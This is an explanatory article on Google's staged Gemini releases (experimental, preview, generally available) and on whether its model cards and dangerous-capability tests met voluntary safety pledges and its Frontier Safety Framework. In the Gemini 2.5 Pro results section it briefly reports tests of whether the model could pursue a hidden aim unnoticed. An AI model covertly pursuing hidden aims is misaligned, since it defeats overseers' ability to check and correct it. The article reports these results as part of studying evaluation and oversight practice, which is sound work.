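# When an AI model counts as deployed: Google's experimental and preview Gemini releases and the promises to test before release

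## How AI models are released in stages, and what is promised before release

Companies that build large AI models usually release them in stages. Staff use a new model first, sometimes with a few invited outsiders. The company often then releases it to the public under a label such as "experimental" or "preview", and declares it finished weeks or months later. Many of the same companies have promised to test their most capable models for serious risks, and to report on the tests, before or when they deploy them. When those tests and reports are due depends on which stage counts as deployment.

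The release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made this a public dispute. On 25 March 2025 Google released what its changelog calls "a public experimental Gemini model". Anyone who signed up could use it for free, but Google had published no safety report on it. Two weeks later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the missing report as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google said it had not published a report because the model was still experimental. It published one three weeks after the public release, by Kahn and Nolan's (2025) count. Whether that was too late depends on whether the 25 March release counted as deployment.

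Gemini 2.5 Pro was a *frontier model*, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Laws on such models add their own thresholds, such as the amount of computing power used in training. The missing report was a *model card*, a short public document on a model's uses, limits and safety results. Some developers publish a longer "system card" instead. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also postpones a detailed technical report until after the 2.5 series becomes generally available.

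Part of the card covers *dangerous-capability tests*, which check whether a model could help someone do grave harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. On one of Google's cybersecurity benchmarks, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping attackers, but not the level at which it would pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. Some governments have set up *testing institutes* that run such tests themselves, including the UK AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

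### Three kinds of promise

"Safety commitments" covers several distinct promises, and a developer can keep one while breaking another. A *testing duty* requires the developer to assess a model's risks before a stated point. A *publication duty* requires it to publish the results. An *outside-access promise* commits it to letting governments or independent testers examine the model. Each has a *trigger*, the event at which it falls due, such as "deployment" or "public release".

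Google writes in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that an internal council reviewed safety data and made the release decisions. If so, the company ran at least some tests before the 25 March release and may have kept a promise to test before deployment, even on a strict reading of "deployment". But this is Google's own account, and it leaves some doubt about the tests for dangerous capabilities. Google also writes that its evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach dangerous levels of capability, so part of the assurance came from a different model.

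The label matters most for publication. The public had nothing to read on 25 March, so Google can only have kept a publication duty tied to deployment if the experimental release did not count as deployment.

Outside access to the model is less clear. In the version of the card dated 9 May, Google mentions external testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but reports only its internal results. PauseAI, a campaign group, accuses Google of breaking a commitment by not stating whether governments took part in the testing, even when reporters asked. This complaint is about disclosure, and a government institute may have had access to the model without anyone outside being able to know.

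### What Google's stages mean

Google uses two sets of labels for release stages. Developers usually access Gemini through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. Versions offered there are labelled "experimental", "preview" or "stable". Google Cloud, the company's computing business for corporate customers, labels all its products as "preview" or "general availability". For a Gemini model, "stable" and "generally available" mean the same thing. In June 2025, Google announced that an upgraded preview of 2.5 Pro would become "the generally available, stable version" within a couple of weeks.

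Google Cloud's launch stages are older than Gemini. Products moved through four stages until 2020, when the company cut the number to two. Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020) describes a launch stage as a signal of a product's "production-worthiness, supportability, polish, and price". That list leaves out danger to other people, which is reasonable enough for databases and storage. But a safety promise that depends on these labels uses them for a new purpose, since they were developed as advice to customers about how far to rely on a product.

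Three bits of jargon recur in the definitions. *Rate limits* are caps on how many requests a customer may send in a given time, a *service-level agreement* is a contractual promise about reliability, and *production use* means running the model inside a product that real customers depend on. In October 2026 the stages differed as follows, going by the API documentation of Google and, for support, the launch-stage terms of Google Cloud:

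| | Experimental | Preview | Stable / generally available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Open to API users | Usually open to the public | Open to all customers |
| Price | Free in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Usually billed, sometimes with a free tier alongside | Billed, often at a price announced during preview |
| Rate limits | Tighter | Possibly tighter | Normal |
| Support | No commitment | No service-level agreement, no commitment to technical support | Service-level agreement where one applies |
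| Notice of withdrawal | None promised | At least two weeks | Retirement date published ahead |
| Production use | Typically unsuitable | Permitted | Recommended |

Google has changed its guidance on using previews in production. In early 2025, it classed experimental models as a kind of preview and said they were therefore "not for production use". It could swap one for another "without prior notice", and it did not guarantee that any of them would become stable. In September 2025, Google's *Gemini models* page still said that a preview "may not be suitable for production use". By July 2026, the page said that a preview "may be used for production" and that Google would give at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing it. That wording was the same in October 2026, and the definition of an experimental model has hardly changed.

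In 2025 Google could defend the preview label by pointing to its own warning that customers should not build on these versions. That defence is now weaker, because although Google Cloud's general terms still limit previews to test environments unless Google states otherwise, Google now allows previews in the Gemini API to be used outside them.

A preview does not always lead quickly to general availability. Google Cloud says its products spend about six months in preview on average. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down on 9 March 2026, and no stable version appears in the changelog. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026 and was still labelled a preview in October. Three faster and cheaper models, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, went straight to general availability in summer 2026. A rule that counted only general availability as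 deployment would never have applied to Gemini 3 Pro, which the public could use for almost four months and which Google advertised as state of the art.

Stable and pre-release versions also differ in how Google withdraws them. Google Cloud gave the stable Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 a retirement date exactly one year after its release. The Deprecation Policy, the contract terms under which Google Cloud retires its services, does not cover versions that have not reached general availability. Google more recently promised two weeks' notice for these versions, but it has given less at least once, if the changelog is complete. It announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026, eleven days ahead.

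### The redirected endpoint of May 2025

An *endpoint* is the address where a developer's software sends requests, and for Gemini it includes the model's name. From 4 April 2025 developers could pay to use "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", in which the final digits stand for 25 March. On 6 May Google released "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06" and redirected requests for the March model to it. One developer whose app had requested 03-25 posted the data returned with a response, which listed the model version as 05-06.

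The main protest was a thread on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. Its author accepted that previews can change or disappear, but argued that a date in a model's name marks a fixed snapshot, by a convention that OpenAI and Anthropic follow, and that Google's documentation had never addressed dated names. Another developer reported that requests had slowed from 20 seconds to more than five minutes. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* covered Jack Darcy, an Australian developer working on a platform for trauma survivors, after the update appeared to disable the settings for Gemini's safety filters. People in distress were apparently already relying on software built on a preview.

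Some replies were unsympathetic. One user pointed out that the March preview had never been a stable model, and another asked what everyone had thought "not for production" meant. A second forum post, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), quotes Google's developer blog as announcing that the old version "now points to the most recent version", so the charge that Google made the switch silently is also a little unfair. Developers had no advance warning, but Google did not promise any for previews at that time. Google answered the protest after eight days and promised to consider the feedback.

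Later in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, users reported that the free experimental endpoint still served the original March model after the paid one had stopped, until Google paused free access, citing high demand. They also found the March model on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for AI models. They compared the dated versions there under fixed settings and got clearly different outputs.

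Google redirected requests again in March 2026, when it closed Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed that name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This is hard to reconcile with a later answer in the forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*. Vu_Thanh_Tung, who was considering a preview for a client's system, was told there that requests to retired names fail. In October 2026 Google also began rerouting requests for two stable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, so requests for a stable model may now go to a different one.

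Evaluators test a particular version of a model, which complicates safety promises because the results may not apply to later versions. In the model card of 9 May, Google reports that it repeated a subset of the cybersecurity tests on the May version, along with a child-safety assessment. For the other dangerous capabilities, it relied on its results for the March version. That may be sensible for a modest update (Google found that neither version reached a dangerous level). But a duty to test "a model" before deployment is incomplete until someone decides how much a model can change before it counts as a new one.

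### Six release situations

Google's labels belong to one company, and pledges and laws have to cover developers that use other labels or none. Across the industry, who can use a frontier model depends on which of these situations it is in:

- **Staff-only use:** only the developer's own employees can use the model, for instance to write code or do research.
- **Selected outside testers:** people or organisations that the developer has invited can use it, often under a confidentiality agreement. Google Cloud describes its invitation-only "early access" in these terms.
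- **An unnamed model on a public comparison site:** any visitor to a site such as LMArena, where people vote on answers from competing models, may be using it without knowing what it is or who made it.
- **A free experimental release:** anyone who signs up can use it at no charge, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025.
- **A paid preview:** any paying customer can use it, though the developer has not yet declared it generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached this point on 4 April 2025.
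- **General availability:** all customers can use it, and the developer supports it for production. Google declared Gemini 2.5 Pro stable on 17 June 2025.

These stages run roughly from the one with the fewest users to the one with the firmest commitment from the developer, but exposure doesn't always increase from one stage to the next. A free experimental release can reach more strangers than a paid preview, and nobody has vetted the people who try an unnamed model on a comparison site.

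## What Google released and when it published safety information

Google now publishes a model card on the day it releases a new Gemini model. In early 2025 its cards came out weeks or months late. Google still rarely publishes detailed results of dangerous-capability tests. In July 2026 it listed a full report on such tests for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

The table covers the main releases from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Release dates come from Google's changelog. Most model card dates come from *Model cards*, an index published by Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documents come from TIME. The last column shows the number of days from first public access to the first card, and then to the first published dangerous-capability results.

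| Gemini model | First public access | First label | General availability | First model card | First dangerous-capability results | Days to card / to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash | 11 Dec 2024 | Experimental | 5 Feb 2025 | By 15 Apr 2025 | Not established | At most 125 / – |
| 2.0 Pro | 5 Feb 2025 | Experimental | Never | None listed | By 9 May 2025, as a comparison in the 2.5 Pro card | – / at most 93 |
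| 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | Experimental | 17 Jun 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 28 Apr 2025 | 22 / 34 |
| 2.5 Flash | 17 Apr 2025 | Preview | 17 Jun 2025 | Not established | Not established | – |
| 2.5 Deep Think | Not in the changelog | – | – | By 1 Aug 2025 | By Nov 2025 | – |
| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Preview | Never | 18 Nov 2025 | Nov 2025, apparently at release | 0 / apparently 0 |
| 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | Preview | None by Oct 2026 | 17 Dec 2025 | Google relied on the 3 Pro results | 0 / – |
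| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | Preview | None by Oct 2026 | 19 Feb 2026 | 19 Feb 2026, in the card | 0 / 0 |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Generally available | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Not established | 0 / – |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | Generally available | 21 Jul 2026 | 21 Jul 2026 | Not established | 0 / – |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | Generally available | 13 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 | Not established | 0 / – |
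| 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | Generally available | 2 Sep 2026 | 2 Sep 2026 | Not established | 0 / – |

The index shows when Google DeepMind last updated each card, so a card must have existed by its listed date but may be older. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the listed date is 27 June 2025, ten weeks after the card's first version. Seven older models in Google's Gemma family all have the same date. Where the listed date is also the release date, as for Gemini 3 Pro and every later model in the table, the card was published on time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the listed date is only the latest date on which the card could have first been published.

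### Gemini 2.0

Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available seven weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it seems to have had no model card in that time. *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, a review Zvi Mowshowitz wrote when 2.5 Pro came out, quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that Google had published no information on either generation. It also quotes Thomas Woodside as saying that, as far as he could tell, Google had not been publishing system cards or evaluation reports for its recent models.

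If they were right, Google published the 2.0 Flash card between 48 and 69 days after general availability. It is less certain that the card was still missing at the start of April, since Google may have published it before the update of 15 April, but the timing of two other cards suggests that it was. Google DeepMind lists 10 April for the smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite's card, the day after Nolan and Kahn's article on the missing 2.5 Pro report, and the first 2.5 Pro card followed on 16 April. If all three cards were first published on the dates listed, Google cleared a backlog within a week of the article.

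Google dropped the experimental label from Gemini 2.0 Flash in February, but the model apparently still had no model card. Google's explanation for the lack of a report on 2.5 Pro, that the model was experimental, would not apply to 2.0 Flash.

Gemini 2.0 Pro has no entry in the index, where a footnote describes it as released "as an experimental model only". Developers could use it from 5 February 2025, and Google did not announce a shutdown date for its endpoint until November. Google included some of 2.0 Pro's results on dangerous-capability tests in the 2.5 Pro card, for comparison with the newer model. The experimental label seems to have coincided with no card at all for 2.0 Pro and a late card for 2.5 Pro.

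### How widely Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers and to paying subscribers of its chatbot app. It opened the model to the app's free users four days later, as 9to5Google reported. That was eighteen days before it published the first model card. TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. Google explained on X: "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

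Google also expected people to build products on the model from the start. In the launch announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, it promised prices within weeks so that people could use 2.5 Pro "with higher rate limits for scaled production use". This conflicted with its own warning against production use. The paid preview followed on 4 April, twelve days before Google published the model card. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that by mid-April Google was also making the model widely available to American college students.

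Google's labels for experimental models were unclear. In March 2025 it told developers that these models would appear as "Preview" in the menu of AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google also called the March version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in its model card, a safety document, until 9 May, when it updated the card and changed the name to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro documents

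On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had gone through "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was on the way. Development evaluations track a model during and after training. Assurance evaluations are safety checks by staff outside the team that built the model.

The first model card appeared two weeks later. It was six pages long by Kahn and Nolan's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He noted that it lacked results from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to trick a model into dangerous answers such as instructions for a bioweapon. He thought the gaps suggested that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and perhaps still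 hadn't finished them. But he said Google might instead have done the tests and now be holding back the results until a model reached all its users.

Google's statement of 2 April could be accurate even if Google was still testing the model for dangerous capabilities when it came out. In the later, longer card, Google treats these tests separately from development and assurance evaluations and gives no dates for them. The tests fall under the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's policy on when severe risks require tests and safeguards. The results are for the March version, which Google could have tested before or after 25 March.

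The longer card came on 28 April, 34 days after release. It ran to 17 pages, and TIME summarised its conclusion as "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in domains including hacking. In the revision of 9 May Google reports results for the March version in four areas:

- **Cybersecurity:** besides the benchmark mentioned earlier, the model took a set of tests in which it had to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. It solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.
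- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model gave accurate and detailed technical answers, some of them potentially usable, but did not consistently get a user past the main obstacles to building a weapon.
- **Research on AI itself:** Google used five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that take a skilled person several hours. In one place it gives an average score of 0.73, where 1 would match a good human solution. In another it puts the model at roughly 10 to 30% of expert performance. Google had recalculated some of these results for the May revision, so the lower figure may be a leftover.
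- **Deception:** the model solved 2 of 5 tests of whether it could pursue a hidden aim unnoticed, and 2 of 11 tests of whether it could understand and use its own situation.

Google calls the danger levels it tests for *critical capability levels*. Below each one it sets an early-warning threshold, or alert threshold, low enough that if a model is under it, the model's successors should not exceed the critical level before the next regular round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google thought that revisions within the next few months could reach the critical level, and it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

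The public could learn of this on 28 April at the earliest, a month after free users got the model. Google had concluded that the model was not yet dangerous, but nobody outside the company could check that conclusion while use of the model spread. Mowshowitz reports that Woodside made this point at launch, saying that Anthropic's latest model had come fairly close to Anthropic's own risk limit on biology and that, without a report, nobody could tell whether Google's new model had passed a similar limit.

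Late safety reports were common that year. TIME notes that OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool in February 2025, as long as Google took to publish its first card. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report on it by late August. But Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI did publish a technical safety report for its o3 and o4-mini models, which it released on the day Google's first card came out. A large developer could evidently publish such a report close to release.

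### The external testers

Google did not name the external testers it mentioned in the longer card or include their results. This omission matters most for chemical weapons, where Google's own testing was thinner. Its internal tests included multiple-choice chemistry questions, but experts assessed the model's longer answers on biological, radiological and nuclear questions and not on chemistry. Google said its external testers covered chemistry, but readers could not see that work.

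Readers also could not tell whether the testers included any government bodies, although Nolan and Kahn noted that Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK AI Security Institute.

When a group of British lawmakers published an open letter about the release in late August 2025, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and other outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that the institute had received the model only after 25 March.

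Google did not say when it gave the institute the model. The institute could have received it within days, before free users did, or much later in the spring. The British government's testing came after deployment if deployment began with the experimental release, but the institute may well have had the model beforehand if deployment means general availability. TIME does not report when the other three groups had access, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Google tested the model for severe risks before the public could use it.

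### General availability and the technical report

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached general availability on 17 June 2025, 84 days after the experimental release. According to 9to5Google, Google said there were "no changes from the 06-05 preview version", so customers had already been using the same model as a preview for twelve days.

Google also applied the label inconsistently across products. Gemini 2.5 Flash became generally available in the Gemini app in May, according to 9to5Google, but developers had only a preview for about another month, until Google released a stable version through the API on 17 June.

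General availability determined when Google would publish the technical report, its most detailed document on the model. Google's stated policy was to publish one "once per model family's release". The report on the 2.5 series was out by 1 August, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it for information on the generally available 2.5 models.

The policy had two weak points. First, Kahn and Nolan report that Bankston worried one report per family might leave out versions that Google adapted for special purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. Second, some families may have no clear date of general availability. Google never declared Gemini 3 Pro generally available, and the introductions to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro cards no longer contain the promise of a technical report.

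Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5, has a model card dated 1 August 2025, but it does not appear in the API changelog, which therefore gives no release date to compare with the card's. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) disclosed that Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that later analysis showed it had not. Prompt publication would matter more for a model like this than for 2.5 Pro, which Google had cleared in every area.

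### Gemini 3 Pro

Google published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) on 18 November 2025, the day it opened the preview to the public, and said the card gave more information than earlier ones. The separate Frontier Safety Framework report has only a month on its cover, but it probably came out the same day. A comment on Mowshowitz's newsletter credits Google with providing "a model card and safety results along with the public release", whereas the previous generation's had come about a month late. Google was therefore able to publish safety results for a model it still labelled a preview.

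According to the report, Google DeepMind runs its dangerous-capability tests for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. It ran the full set on Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on the older version of Google's cybersecurity benchmark. On a newer version, it solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. The model passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach any critical level.

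Google also disclosed more about outside testing than it had in the spring. It summarised the testers' findings, though it still did not name the groups that tested the model. For chemical and biological risks, testers concluded that Gemini 3 Pro might save trained people time but offered less skilled users little help and sometimes set them back. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second of four levels on a scale that ends at catastrophic. The only outside group Google named, Panoplia Laboratories, had run a laboratory trial with novices using an older Gemini model.

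Google's outside testers worked on "a similar earlier version" of the model, and Google also ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version. It then used general capability tests and limited extra weapons checks to decide that the final version had not changed enough to need a full repeat. This is a reasonable way to finish testing before a launch, since developers often adjust a model until shortly before release. But it means that a safety report published on release day can be based partly on tests of a model the public never used.

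The changelog lists a generally available model called Gemini 3 Pro Image, but that model is an image generator. Google declared it stable in May 2026, eleven weeks after withdrawing Gemini 3 Pro, which was still a preview at the time.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

Google published a model card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the day of release, but no separate framework report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) ends with a table of results from a full evaluation. For more detail, it refers readers to the three-month-old report on Gemini 3 Pro, a weaker model. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had run the tests but published only "a quick summary".

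In the summary, Google DeepMind reports an average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the RE-Bench tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, both models did better than the human reference solutions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold for AI research, but did not give the threshold in the card. The model did pass the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Google mentions no outside testers in the card, so it is less informative on that point than the November report.

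For Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model from December 2025, Google relied on tests it had already done. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level and that 3 Flash was less capable. That argument is sound if 3 Flash is weaker than 3 Pro in every area that matters.

The argument is harder to apply to the Flash models of 2026. Google built each one on the one before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) traces 3.5 Flash back to 3 Flash, and by September Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) described a model three steps later. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model that should have stayed ahead of them, for June 2026, but Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that it still had not been released. By then 3.8 Flash was Google's best model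 on a widely watched performance index, so Google had no stronger public Gemini model whose tests could cover it. Google also said that automated agents had helped to refine the underlying models, which makes the missing detail on AI research more important.

All four of these Flash models had a card on the day of release, but it is unclear whether each card contained new dangerous-capability results. In July 2026, after 3.5 Flash had come out, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed only one separate report, for Gemini 3 Pro. Google has used the preview label less for its main models. After Gemini 4 Argon in October, it released Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen as generally available on 10 and 12 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's changelog. It is unclear how soon Google published safety information for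 those two models.

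## What the voluntary pledges and Google's own framework say

The main voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 do not define the event by which companies must fulfil them. The White House commitments of July 2023 apply to "public releases", which on an ordinary reading include free experimental releases and paid previews. At the Bletchley and Seoul summits, governments and companies used the word "deploy" instead, without defining it. Under the current version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model is deployed externally once Google releases it to anyone outside the company, whatever the label. But Google wrote that definition in April 2026, a year after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

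### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that Google and other AI companies made to the Biden administration. Two of them depend on a release. The first is to have staff and outsiders red-team new models, with a detailed programme "for all major public releases" of models the commitments cover. The sixth is to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. The company may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

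The commitments therefore require testing and publication. Companies must draw on independent experts for their red-teaming and work towards sharing information with governments, but they do not promise to give any government or institute a model to test.

The document does not define "major", "significant" or "public release". In ordinary English, a release is public when the public can use the model. By that standard, the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the paid preview were both public, and Google itself called the experimental release public. Google could only argue that the experimental release was not "significant", which would be difficult because it gave the model to all the free users of its app within days.

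The scope clause leaves a developer more room for interpretation. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, most of the Gemini models released since late 2024 are probably in scope. If the frontier moves, a company must report on a new model only if it is more powerful than everything already on the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably qualifies either way, since reviewers called it the new state of the art. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and faster model whose card was also late, might qualify only if the frontier is fixed at July 2023.

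The sixth commitment also has no deadline. It requires only that a report exist for each release. The White House writes in the introduction that companies must make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this means testing them and making the results public. This suggests that a report should be out by the day of release, but the introduction sets out principles, not the numbered commitments. A card published three weeks after release is therefore more consistent with the sixth commitment than with the introduction.

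The companies intended these promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The document leaves open whether a European law or a US state law would be enough to end them.

The G7 governments agreed a similar code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, through the Hiroshima process. Under the code, developers should assess risks before and throughout deployment and placement on the market, and publish transparency reports on all new significant releases. An experimental or preview release would call for a report if it is significant. The code is no clearer than the summit texts about whether such a release also counts as deployment. European law defines "placement on the market", but the code does not.

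### Bletchley and the dispute of 2024

Google and Google DeepMind took part in a session on testing at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement of what the participants agreed. They acknowledged that developers' new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", and thought that governments should ensure that outside evaluations also take place before and after deployment.

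The statement does not define "deployed" or set how long tests must last. It records a shared acknowledgement that testing matters, which is weaker than a promise by each company to test. Governments plan to share test results with one another where they can do so safely, but no company commits to publish results or hand over a model.

British officials described the arrangement in stronger terms. A UK government press release (2023) announced a plan to test models "both pre- and post-deployment". In a government answer on the UK Parliament website, ministers welcomed companies' commitments to let the new AI Safety Institute test their frontier models before deployment. The AI Safety Newsletter quotes Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as announcing that governments and companies would test new models "before they are released".

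*Safety first?*, an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the AI Safety Institute access before release, and that they made this promise before the summit began. Accounts therefore differ on who made the promise, when they made it, and whether it concerned release or deployment.

The dispute in 2024 was about whether the companies had kept their promises. The AI Safety Newsletter, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give the institute their models before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

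The institute, known as AISI, was more positive. It wrote in its *Fourth progress report* that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". Both accounts may be right, since a company can discuss access for months without granting it. The companies may also have agreed to more in private than the chair's statement shows. The published statement contains no promise of access, so it is hard to show from that statement alone that any of them broke a promise.

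The difference between "released" and "deployed" matters for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the institute got the model only after the free experimental release. That was too late to meet the promise Sunak described, but Google could argue that it was soon enough to meet a promise about deployment. Google has not said whether it shared the model before the paid preview opened.

### The Seoul commitments

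The UK government first published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Some press accounts give the wrong month, including Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), which places the summit in February. Sixteen companies, including Google, accepted the commitments at the time, and four more had joined by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

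The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, three of which matter most for a model released under an experimental or preview label.

Paragraph I, which covers testing, commits companies to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout their life, "including before deploying that model or system", and before and during training where appropriate. Companies should take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so one that relies only on its own tests does not clearly break the commitment.

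The Frontier AI Safety Commitments define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and they also define "home governments". They do not define "deploy", although the word appears throughout, usually paired with "develop". In paragraph IV, for instance, companies commit in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments have no separate category for a public trial. An experimental release could count as the last step of development, because the developer is still gathering feedback, or as the first step of deployment, because outsiders are using the model. The status of a paid preview is also ambiguous, because the commitments do not make payment a criterion for deployment.

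Paragraph VII commits companies to provide "public transparency on the implementation" of the previous six paragraphs. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but they should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. It is unclear how specific the public information must be, so a company might claim to satisfy the paragraph with a general account of how it tests models, without reporting on any particular model.

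The introduction to the commitments comes closer to requiring a model card. In it, the companies affirm that they will follow current best practices, including to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Nolan describes this as a promise to report both capabilities and risk assessments, but the introduction's list doesn't include risk assessments. Paragraph VII covers transparency about them, with exceptions.

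Neither passage sets a deadline. The only deadline in the commitments is for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Even if the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a deployment, the Seoul text does not require a report on the day of deployment. A critic who thinks Google published too late has to find the deadline elsewhere, perhaps in the "current best practices" that the companies affirmed. But paragraph VII does not depend on deployment either, so Google cannot postpone a duty under it just by showing that an experimental model is not yet deployed.

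In Paragraph VIII, companies commit to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. Because of the words "if at all," a company that lets no outsiders test its models can comply by disclosing that fact. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, made the wider point that no rulebook requires developers to share their models for evaluation.

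The definition of "home governments" weakens any claim that Google owed access to the British institute in particular. A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google accepted the commitments, and its home government is that of the United States. British testers would fall into the looser category of other evaluators, whose results a company should consider as appropriate.

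### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's framework applies the Seoul commitments to the company's own models, though Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version on 17 May, four days before the commitments. The second version came out in the week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. In July 2026, Google DeepMind listed four versions, the newest being 3.1.

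Google's framework has separate triggers for when the company must test a model for dangerous capabilities and when it must approve a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The second trigger applies only if a model reaches a critical capability level. The table covers safety cases for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

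| Version | When dangerous-capability tests are due | When Google must approve a safety case | Does the safety-case rule cover experimental releases and previews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | At intervals set by computing power and time | Before "deployment", where the stricter safeguards apply | Unclear |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly" | Before "general availability deployment" | Apparently not |
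| 3.0, September 2025 | For the first "external deployment" | Before "external deployments" | Yes, on the natural reading |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Before the first "external deployment" | Before "external deployments" | Yes, by definition |

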